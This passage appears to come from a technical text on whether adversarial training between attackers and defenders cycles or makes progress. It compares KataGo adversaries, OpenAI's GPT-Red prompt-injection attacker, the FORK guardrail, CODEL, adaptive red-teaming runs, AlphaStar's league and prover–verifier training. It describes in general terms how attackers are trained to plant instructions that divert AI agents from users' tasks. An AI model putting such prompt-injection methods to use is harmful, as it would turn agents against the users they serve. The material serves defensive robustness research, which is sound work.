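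All nine adversaries and both new ones used cyclic groups. The variants differ in the size and position of the group and in the stones inside it. A human who understands one variant has little trouble with the others, but KataGo had to learn to handle them one at a time. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. An adversary retrained against the resulting program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack.

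In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the defender's training data still contained games from all the earlier rounds, which they give as the reason it kept its old defences. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a defender trains only on the latest attack. The adversary's training data no longer included games from earlier rounds, yet its newer attacks still worked against old defenders.

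### GPT-Red's ladder of attackers

An attacker has many more possible moves against a language model than on a Go board. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The attacker earns a reward when its attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting an attack.

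In a smaller preliminary experiment, the attacker tried to make a model disobey instructions from a higher authority, such as an app's developer. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. To check whether the attacker was forgetting earlier skills, Wallace and colleagues played saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against all versions of the defender.

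This is strong evidence against a loop among the saved versions. If later attackers do better against every defender, no two attackers can form a matching-pennies block. The word "almost" allows for an occasional block, but not for a contest that regularly returns to old strategies. The defenders also appear to have made progress, since they became steadily more robust on separate tests and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn.

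But a ladder of attackers can hide a loop of attacks. Suppose the adversary in the two-check game may test both of its tricks on the verifier before submitting one:

| | Redo the sums | Compare with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Misread the problem** | +1 | −1 |
| **Slip in a false sum** | −1 | +1 |
| **Test both, submit the one that works** | +1 | +1 |

The adversary in the third row beats both checks because testing lets it move second. The two tricks still form a loop, but an adversary that can test them doesn't have to follow it. If every attacker in a cross-play matrix can test drafts, the matrix may rank the attackers by how well they search, even if each attack works against only some of the defenders.

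Finding a loop among the attacks themselves requires saving the attacks and replaying them unchanged. Wallace and colleagues did this with an early version of GPT-Red that had trained against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks that had succeeded against one defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always work, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

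Failed transfers alone don't establish a loop, because the defenders may still have a clear overall ranking, where attacks that beat the most robust defender also beat all the others. In another replay test, GPT-Red's attacks usually succeeded more often against earlier GPT-5 models than against later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often, as one would expect if the later models were generally more robust.

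In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a group of defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to probe each one. The researchers also trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. Those attackers did better against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they too were more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack.

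OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. In a simulated prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-Red had trained on models up to GPT-5.5, so the contest tested a new defender against the previous round's attacker. In the Go experiment, the ninth defender also did very well against the previous round's attacker, but adversaries trained specifically against that defender still found ways to win. The contest was harder for GPT-5.6 than a replay of old attacks, since GPT-Red could test drafts on it and revise them. But researchers would have to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 to estimate how exploitable GPT-5.6 is.

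### A possible loop in FORK

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow a more direct test for matching-pennies blocks. The defender is a *guardrail*, a language model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. When the guardrail rejects an action, it writes a message to help the agent continue with the user's real task. The attacker can also read that message and may learn from it what to try next.

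After every round of training, language models revised each side's written collection of lessons, while its neural network stayed fixed. The attackers (A) and guardrails (D) took turns, producing A1, D2, A3, D4, A5, D6, A7 and D8 in that order. The initial guardrail, D0, had no lessons. Man and colleagues then played every attacker against every guardrail on 65 training tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one. Each entry in their matrix is the percentage of harmful goals that the attacker achieved within five attempts.

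No attacker was strongest against every guardrail. A5 did best against D0, D2 and D4, A3 did best against D6, and A7 did best against D8. So the attackers, unlike those in the GPT-Red experiment, do not form a single ranking. But a change of strongest attacker produces a loop only if the ranking of the guardrails reverses too. The results that Man and colleagues quote are enough to check this for two of the attackers and three of the guardrails:

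| | D2 | D4 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A3** | 37.5 | 31.2 | at least 39.1 |
| **A5** | more than 37.5 | 35.9 | 37.5 |

The two inexact entries are inferred from the list of strongest attackers. A3 was the strongest attacker against D6, so it scored at least A7's 39.1%. A5 was the strongest against D2, so it must have beaten A3's 37.5%.

The four entries for A3 and A5 against D4 and D6 contain no loop. The attacker prefers A5 against D4 and A3 against D6, but the defender always prefers D4, which lets through fewer attacks than D6 in both rows. Once the defender has moved to D4, it has no reason to go back.

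A3 and A5 form a cycle with D2 and D6. Starting from A3 against D2, the attacker gains by switching to A5. The defender then does better by switching to D6, after which the attacker does better by returning to A3, and the defender by returning to D2. These four entries form a matching-pennies block.

Alternating best responses would leave this block immediately, however, because D4 is better than both D2 and D6 against either attacker. If A5 succeeds against D8 at least 35.9% of the time, they would then settle on A5 against D4, which is a pure equilibrium, and D4 is a safe defence outside the loop. If A5 succeeds less often, D8 is the better reply to A5. But A7 is the best reply to D8, and D4 is better than D8 against A7, so the matrix has no pure equilibrium for them to settle on.

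The block is weak evidence because it may depend on a single task. Each of the 65 tasks accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, which is roughly the difference between 37.5% and 39.1%. A success rate near 37.5% over so few tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. The matrix also comes from one training run and uses the training tasks, so it can't show whether the reversal would appear on new tasks or in a second run.

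A larger difference is a clearer sign of a cycle. A3 succeeded 31.2% of the time against D4 but at least 39.1% against D6, so the later guardrail was worse at stopping an old attacker than the earlier one. The gap is about five tasks, which is also small enough to be due to chance.

The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against D0 to 36.5% against D2 and 32.7% against D4, and the two later guardrails did no better. Each new attacker still did 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points better than the previous one against the current guardrail. Someone watching only the latest attacker and guardrail would have seen both sides keep adapting and missed that the guardrails had stopped improving overall. Man and colleagues chose to deploy D4 instead of either later guardrail because it had the lowest worst-case success rate. It also had the lowest average.

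### Training against only the latest opponent

FORK normally trains each side against a selection of past opponents. Man and colleagues also trained a version in which each side faced only the latest opponent. In 474 new scenarios where the attacker adapted to the guardrail's messages, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against this version and 31.1% of the time against the normal one, a difference of 5.1 points. On AgentDojo, a standard set of fixed prompt-injection attacks, the difference was only 0.6 points.

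If the two versions had faced separate samples of 474 scenarios, a difference of 5.1 points would be about 1.7 standard errors. Using the same scenarios for both probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But each version was trained only once, and luck in training could easily account for a few points.

A loop could explain this result, but the comparison used a separate language model as the attacker, not the saved attackers from earlier rounds. The comparison therefore shows that the guardrail became less robust overall, but not whether old weaknesses had returned.

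Another version of the guardrail trained against an attacker that never learned, and attacks against it succeeded 35.8% of the time. So training against only the latest version of a learning attacker made the guardrail no harder to attack. It did help the agent complete somewhat more of its legitimate tasks under attack, 67.5% compared with 64.2% when the attacker did not learn.

### Freezing one side

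Some experiments don't play all the saved versions against each other, but freeze one side to see what the other does alone. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, trained a language model to resist prompt injections that are disguised as part of the user's task. The attacker was a search procedure that varied the time, method and wording of each injection, and favoured attacks that the defender was slow to notice. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

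| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides adapt** | 29.4% | 3.2% after nine more rounds |
| **Only the defender adapts** | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds |
| **Only the attacker adapts** | 27.3% | 66.2% by the end |

In the last row, the search found many successful attacks against a fixed defender, but fewer and fewer against one that also adapted. In a pure matching-pennies loop, each new attack would have succeeded as often as the first, so this decline suggests that the defender made real progress.

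However, the search may have overlooked old attacks that had started to work again. It kept its records between rounds and favored the methods with the best past results. It sometimes returned to neglected methods, but a method that had failed against several defenders would have had a low priority. To check for a loop, Yang and colleagues would have to replay the successful attacks from every round against the final defender.

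Their tests with other attackers are somewhat reassuring. AutoDojo and ASPI, two separate sets of attacks that adapt to the defence being tested, succeeded against the final defender 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Those rates are higher than the 3.2% at the end of training but lower than against the other defences in the comparison. The defender trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist that set almost completely, but it let through 9.7% of attacks in the main AgentDojo test, compared with 4.2% for the defender trained against an adapting attacker.

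Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, froze the defender in one run and updated it after every second attacker update in another. The attackers were language models that tried to get harmful answers out of a smaller model. Tava tested both attackers against the same original, untrained defender, which makes their results directly comparable:

| | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
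|---|---|---|
| **Trained against the frozen defender** | 61% | 67% |
| **Trained against the changing defender** | 50% | 84% |

By the end, the attacker trained against a changing defender beat the original defender more often than the attacker trained only against that original. It had learned to beat later defenders without losing its ability to beat the first, which fits steady improvement better than a cycle. But Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical.

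Tava also examined which attacks kept working. In a matching-pennies loop, attacks that have just succeeded should fail once the defender updates. In the run with the changing defender, new attacks that resembled a recent success did about 14 percentage points better than other attacks right after a defender update, and about 13 points better when the defender had not changed, so the updates gave the attacker no reason to change direction. But the updates were very small, at about 12 training steps each, and attacks kept succeeding against the updated defender. A defender that responded more strongly might have produced a different result.

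Both attackers also lost much of their variety. Tava measured how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning, as a share of the initial level. After 12 updates, this share was 89% with the changing defender and 50% with the frozen one. After 24, it was 55% and 52%. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it, which agrees with the OpenAI researchers' experience of training against a single defender. Near the end, at least 80% of the training attacks in both runs began with the same four words.

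## What training against past opponents changes

In the three-by-three game with a loop beside a safe defence, a verifier that answers only the latest trick never picks the quick check. A verifier that remembers both tricks does. Here are the adversary's payoffs again:

| | Redo the sums | Compare with the wording | Quick version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread the problem** | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
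| **Slip in a false sum** | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| **Skip the awkward step** | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

When the adversary uses misreadings and false sums equally often, it averages 0 against each specialised check and −0.5 against the quick check, so the quick check is the defender's best reply. When the defender uses the two specialised checks equally often, the adversary averages 0 with a misreading or a false sum and +0.5 by skipping the awkward step, so skipping is its best reply. Both sides therefore leave the loop and reach the saddle point, where the adversary skips the awkward step and the defender uses the quick check.

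Players that train against every past opponent also stay at the saddle point. Suppose each side has met both of the other's original strategies once and the saddle-point strategy $k$ times. Against all those attacks, a specialised check would concede a total of $1-1+0.5k=0.5k$, while the quick check concedes $-0.5-0.5+0=-1$, so the defender keeps the quick check. The attacker keeps skipping the step because that earns a total of +1, while either old trick would earn $-0.5k$.

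A memory that holds only the last two opponents is less reliable. After the first skipped step, the verifier remembers that step and one old trick, such as a misreading. Comparing with the wording and the quick check now both average −0.25. If the verifier breaks such ties by choosing the specialised check, and the adversary breaks its ties by choosing an old trick, the contest keeps cycling. The tie disappears if the verifier judges each defence by its worst result against the two remembered attacks, because it concedes at most 0 with the quick check and 0.5 when comparing with the wording.

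### Memory without a safe defence

The original two-check game has no safe defence, because whichever check the verifier picks, one of the tricks always gets through. Training against past opponents, however many, therefore cannot help the verifier find a safe defence.

Training against past opponents slows the cycle. Suppose both sides respond to the average of every opponent they have met, and change strategy only when that is strictly better. As before, the adversary starts by misreading the problem and the verifier starts by redoing the sums. The verifier then checks against the problem's wording for 4 turns, redoes the sums for 8, checks against the wording for 12, and so on. The stretches get longer because each new opponent is a smaller share of the average. But the latest verifier always relies on a single check, so its exploitability stays at 1.

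Drawing a saved verifier at random for each solution is safer than using any one of them. Exploitability with random draws is 0.6 after the first 5 versions and 0.22 after 41. Training against a mixture of all past opponents is called *fictitious play*. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all past strategies converges to an equilibrium, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. To benefit from this, the developer has to deploy the mixture and not just its newest member, and even then half of the wrong solutions get through.

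### How large the memory has to be

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues asked how many past strategies a learner has to keep. Their simplest result applies to games with strict layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The learner stores a fixed number of strategies, and each new strategy has to beat all the stored ones before it replaces one of them.

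Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors. A learner that stores only one strategy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A learner that stores rock and paper can't add scissors, because scissors lose to rock, so its next strategy has to come from a higher layer. More generally, a new strategy can never come from a layer below that of the strongest stored one. Each new strategy from the same layer takes up a place in the memory, and once the memory holds the whole layer, the next strategy has to come from a higher one.

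The memory therefore has to be at least as large as the layer containing its strongest member. If training starts below the widest layer, the memory has to be at least as large as that layer. Layers above the widest one get smaller, so a memory that is already large enough doesn't need to grow.

The formal statement is too permissive because it lets the learner discard any stored strategy. A learner that stores rock and two very weak strategies could keep the weak ones forever while replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Discarding the oldest strategy, as in the experiments, prevents this.

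Convergence here only means reaching the top layer. If every player in the two-check game has one attack and one defence, all four players are in a single layer, and nothing beats all of them. Training would stop there without finding a safe strategy.

Real games don't have such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues proved a second result for Nash clusters, the groups found by repeatedly solving a game. If the memory contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats everything in the memory belongs to a higher cluster. This is because a strategy that beats every member of a cluster also beats the cluster's equilibrium mix, which no strategy in the same or a lower cluster can do.

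Among the five board-game players from earlier, Novice beats Bold, so a learner that trained only against Bold could become Novice and fall to the cluster below. Only Expert beats all three players in the middle cluster (Bold, Patient and Tricky).

### Critical population sizes

The experiments used the same agents as the study of cluster sizes. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest agents. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Choosing the weakest makes the test hard because it favours the agents that bring the least progress.

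In the real games, small populations cycled. Larger ones got stronger before getting stuck in a cycle below the top. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best agents in almost all experiments. In the Elo game, where ratings decide every match, a population of one was enough.

Beating the population on average is a weaker requirement than beating every member. With rock and paper in memory, paper qualifies again because it beats rock and draws with itself. Once memory holds two papers, scissors qualifies because it beats both and loses only to rock, so the cycle continues, but more slowly. The experiments therefore don't test the theorems directly, though training against a random mix of old opponents usually rewards average performance too.

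No population was large enough for the disc game, and the payoff formula explains why. The payoff $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$ is linear in the opponent $w$, so the average result against a population equals the result against a single opponent at the population's average position:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(v,w_i)=\phi(v,\bar w),\qquad \bar w=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i.$$

Unless $\bar w$ is exactly at the centre, every strategy less than half a turn behind it wins on average. Adding one of these strategies moves the average around the disc, and the cycle continues. With more members, the average moves more slowly, but the game still has no higher level of skill to reach.

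Czarnecki and colleagues say that measuring how wide a real game's widest layer is would require searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. They use the theory to explain why a limited memory often works, not to choose its size. They also expect a learner that starts with strong strategies, for example by imitating people, to need less memory because it starts above the widest part. A verifier built from a capable language model might have the same advantage, if its game narrows towards the top at all.

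### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which reached the highest human league in StarCraft II in 2019, is the best-known system that trained against its own past versions. *AlphaStar* (2019), a post by its developer DeepMind, identifies forgetting as the problem with ordinary self-play, because an agent can keep improving against its current version while losing the ability to beat an earlier one. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, which trains the agent against all its past versions equally, didn't produce strong agents either.

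Part of the reason is waste. By late in training, the agent beats many old versions almost every time and learns little from doing it again. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents according to how hard they were to beat. An opponent that the agent beats with probability $x$ gets games in proportion to

$$f(x)=(1-x)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With $p=2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets 25 times as many games as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that it always beats gets none.

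They compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the contest, with one map and both players using the same one of the game's three factions. For each agent, they recorded the lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the course of training. The Elo ratings come from games against a separate set of test agents:

| Training opponents | Lowest win rate against a past version | Elo rating |
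|---|---|---|
| **Latest version only** | 46% | 1,519 |
| **All past versions equally** | 69% | 1,143 |
| **Mostly the hardest past versions** | 70% | 1,273 |
| **Half latest, half hardest past versions** | 71% | 1,540 |

Training only against the latest version made the agent more likely to forget how to beat earlier ones. The 46% win rate may exaggerate this slightly, because the lowest of many measured win rates tends to be low partly by chance, but that applies to all four rows.

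Surprisingly, the forgetful self-play agent was almost as strong as the best agent. The Elo formula predicts that it would win about 90% of its games against the agent trained equally on all past versions. Training on past versions protected old skills but took time that the agent could have spent learning new ones. Half-and-half training protected old skills without this loss of strength. The half-and-half agent's 21-point lead over the self-play agent corresponds to winning about 53% of their games, a difference that luck in training could explain.

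Old versions also can't teach an agent to resist a strategy that none of them has used. The full system, called the *league*, therefore included agents whose only job was to find weaknesses:

- *Main agents* trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were for past main agents they could no longer beat and for old exploiters.
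- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents. After succeeding or running out of time, each one left a frozen copy in the league and started again from the imitation of human players.
- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat every player in the league, including all the saved ones.

The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. A main exploiter is much like the fresh attacker that researchers train to estimate a defender's exploitability, except that the defender then trains against it. In the simplified contest, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Training against attacks aimed at the agent's weaknesses therefore improved it much more than adding past versions to self-play did.

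The full run showed little sign of a loop. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium among all players saved up to each point in training and found that most of the weight was on recent ones. If old strategies had repeatedly regained their effectiveness, old players should have regained weight. The main exploiters also became less successful over time. But the matches against people were anonymous, so no human could study AlphaStar over many games to look for a weakness. The developers acknowledge that they didn't measure how it would cope with such study.

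### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past opponents used in training and counted the cycles. They used a language model to write programs, called warriors, for the 1984 game Core War. Warriors share one simulated computer memory, where each can overwrite the others' instructions. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running.

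In each round, the language model wrote variants of existing warriors, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones for each style of play. The aim was to find a new champion that would do well in a battle against all the earlier champions, which did not change.

As a baseline, the researchers ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written ones, so the search had mostly produced specialists.

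Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. On average, a champion's *generality*, the share of human warriors it beat or drew with, rose over the rounds. One of the best champions, which they picked as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1% and drew with another 4.4%.

To test the effect of memory, the experiment varied the number of past champions that each new warrior had to face. Three champions from the same run counted as a cycle if the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Raising the number of past champions from one to ten reduced the total number of cycles by 77%.

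Training against past opponents was almost certain to reduce the number of cycles, because a set of champions that each beat all their predecessors has no cycles. Some cycles remained, so some champions still lost to an earlier one. One likely reason is that the champions trained in battles with many warriors at once, whereas the count of cycles used duels.

Generality rose for every length of memory, even when each warrior faced only the previous champion. Those runs had many cycles and still produced better programs, so cycles among champions don't prove that training has stopped making progress. But every search started from all the earlier champions, so even short-memory runs could build on old programs that new warriors no longer had to fight. This may have helped those runs keep their gains, and it also made old strategies easy to bring back.

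Core War is a symmetric game, since every warrior both attacks and defends, and all warriors come from the same set of possible programs. So we can't assume the drop in cycles carries over directly to a verifier and its adversary.

### Old solutions in verifier training

In prover–verifier training, the verifier's training data also includes solutions from past opponents. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds. They kept the total number of solutions per problem fixed, so newer solutions replaced some older ones.

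Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of each round, so only the solutions from earlier provers carry over, and the verifier has no earlier training to forget. Without those solutions, each verifier would learn only from the latest prover, which would be the simplest form of alternating best responses.

The prover has no such memory and trains against the current verifier alone. In the three-by-three game, a memory on the verifier's side is enough:

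1. The adversary misreads the problem, and the verifier compares with the wording.
2. The adversary slips in a false sum. The verifier now remembers both tricks and picks the quick check.
3. The adversary skips the awkward step, its best reply, and the verifier keeps the quick check.

Kim and Lee, who separate solving a problem from writing a checkable solution, also store outputs from every earlier round, but they weight round $i$ in proportion to $2^i$. The newest round always makes up just over half of the mixture, and by round 8 the original model's outputs make up 1/511 of it, about 0.2%.

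Such a short memory can still stop a loop in the three-by-three game. If the adversary has been alternating between two tricks for a long time, doubling weights give the latest trick about two thirds of the total. The specialised check for that trick then averages $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, while the quick check scores −0.5, which is better because lower scores favour the defender. The quick check stays ahead as long as the latest trick has less than three quarters of the weight, a limit that tripling the weights each round would reach. A safe defence that was only slightly better than the specialised checks against an even mix of tricks would need more even weights.

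Neither paper tests what happens without the old solutions. In both papers, the adversary needed more training to fool the verifier in later rounds, which suggests progress. But Kirchner and colleagues chose the proportions of old and new solutions partly by whether the verifier became more robust from round to round, so they had already seen this progress when they settled on the mixture they report.

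Keeping old solutions doesn't guarantee progress, since some of their other runs also kept them and did worse. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. With a different reward for the prover, the amount of training the adversary needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. They hadn't tuned the proportions separately for these runs, which may partly explain the worse results.

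FORK comes closer to the missing test by comparing training against only the latest attacker with training against a selection of past ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Settling the question for verifiers would require training several with the old solutions and several without them, then testing every verifier against the saved provers from every round.

### The price of remembering

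If each new verifier trains on a fixed number of solutions from every earlier adversary, the hundredth round takes a hundred times as much compute as the first. If the total number of solutions is fixed, each adversary's share shrinks as more adversaries are added. AlphaStar's league saved almost 900 players, so if all were sampled equally, an exploit used by only one of them would come up in about one game in 900. Vinyals and colleagues warn that an agent could ignore such an exploit.

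Training exploiters takes extra computation. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and nine of the twelve were exploiters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this extra computation as a drawback of the method. OpenAI similarly needed more computation to train GPT-Red against many defenders.

Training against old opponents can also waste time, because an adversary's clumsy early tricks may stay in training long after every plausible verifier can stop them. Whether old opponents are worth keeping depends on which opponents the system will face. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program to take advantage of weak players, and keeps the program's past versions because their flaws give it practice against varied opponents.

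Dropping easy opponents saves time but can bring back the original problem, since the verifier may lose a defence it no longer practises. AlphaStar's developers dealt with this by continually re-estimating win rates against all saved players, including those the main agents hardly ever trained against, and giving more games to any that started winning again. A verifier's developer could likewise replay a sample of each old attack after every round and put only those that have begun to work again back into training.
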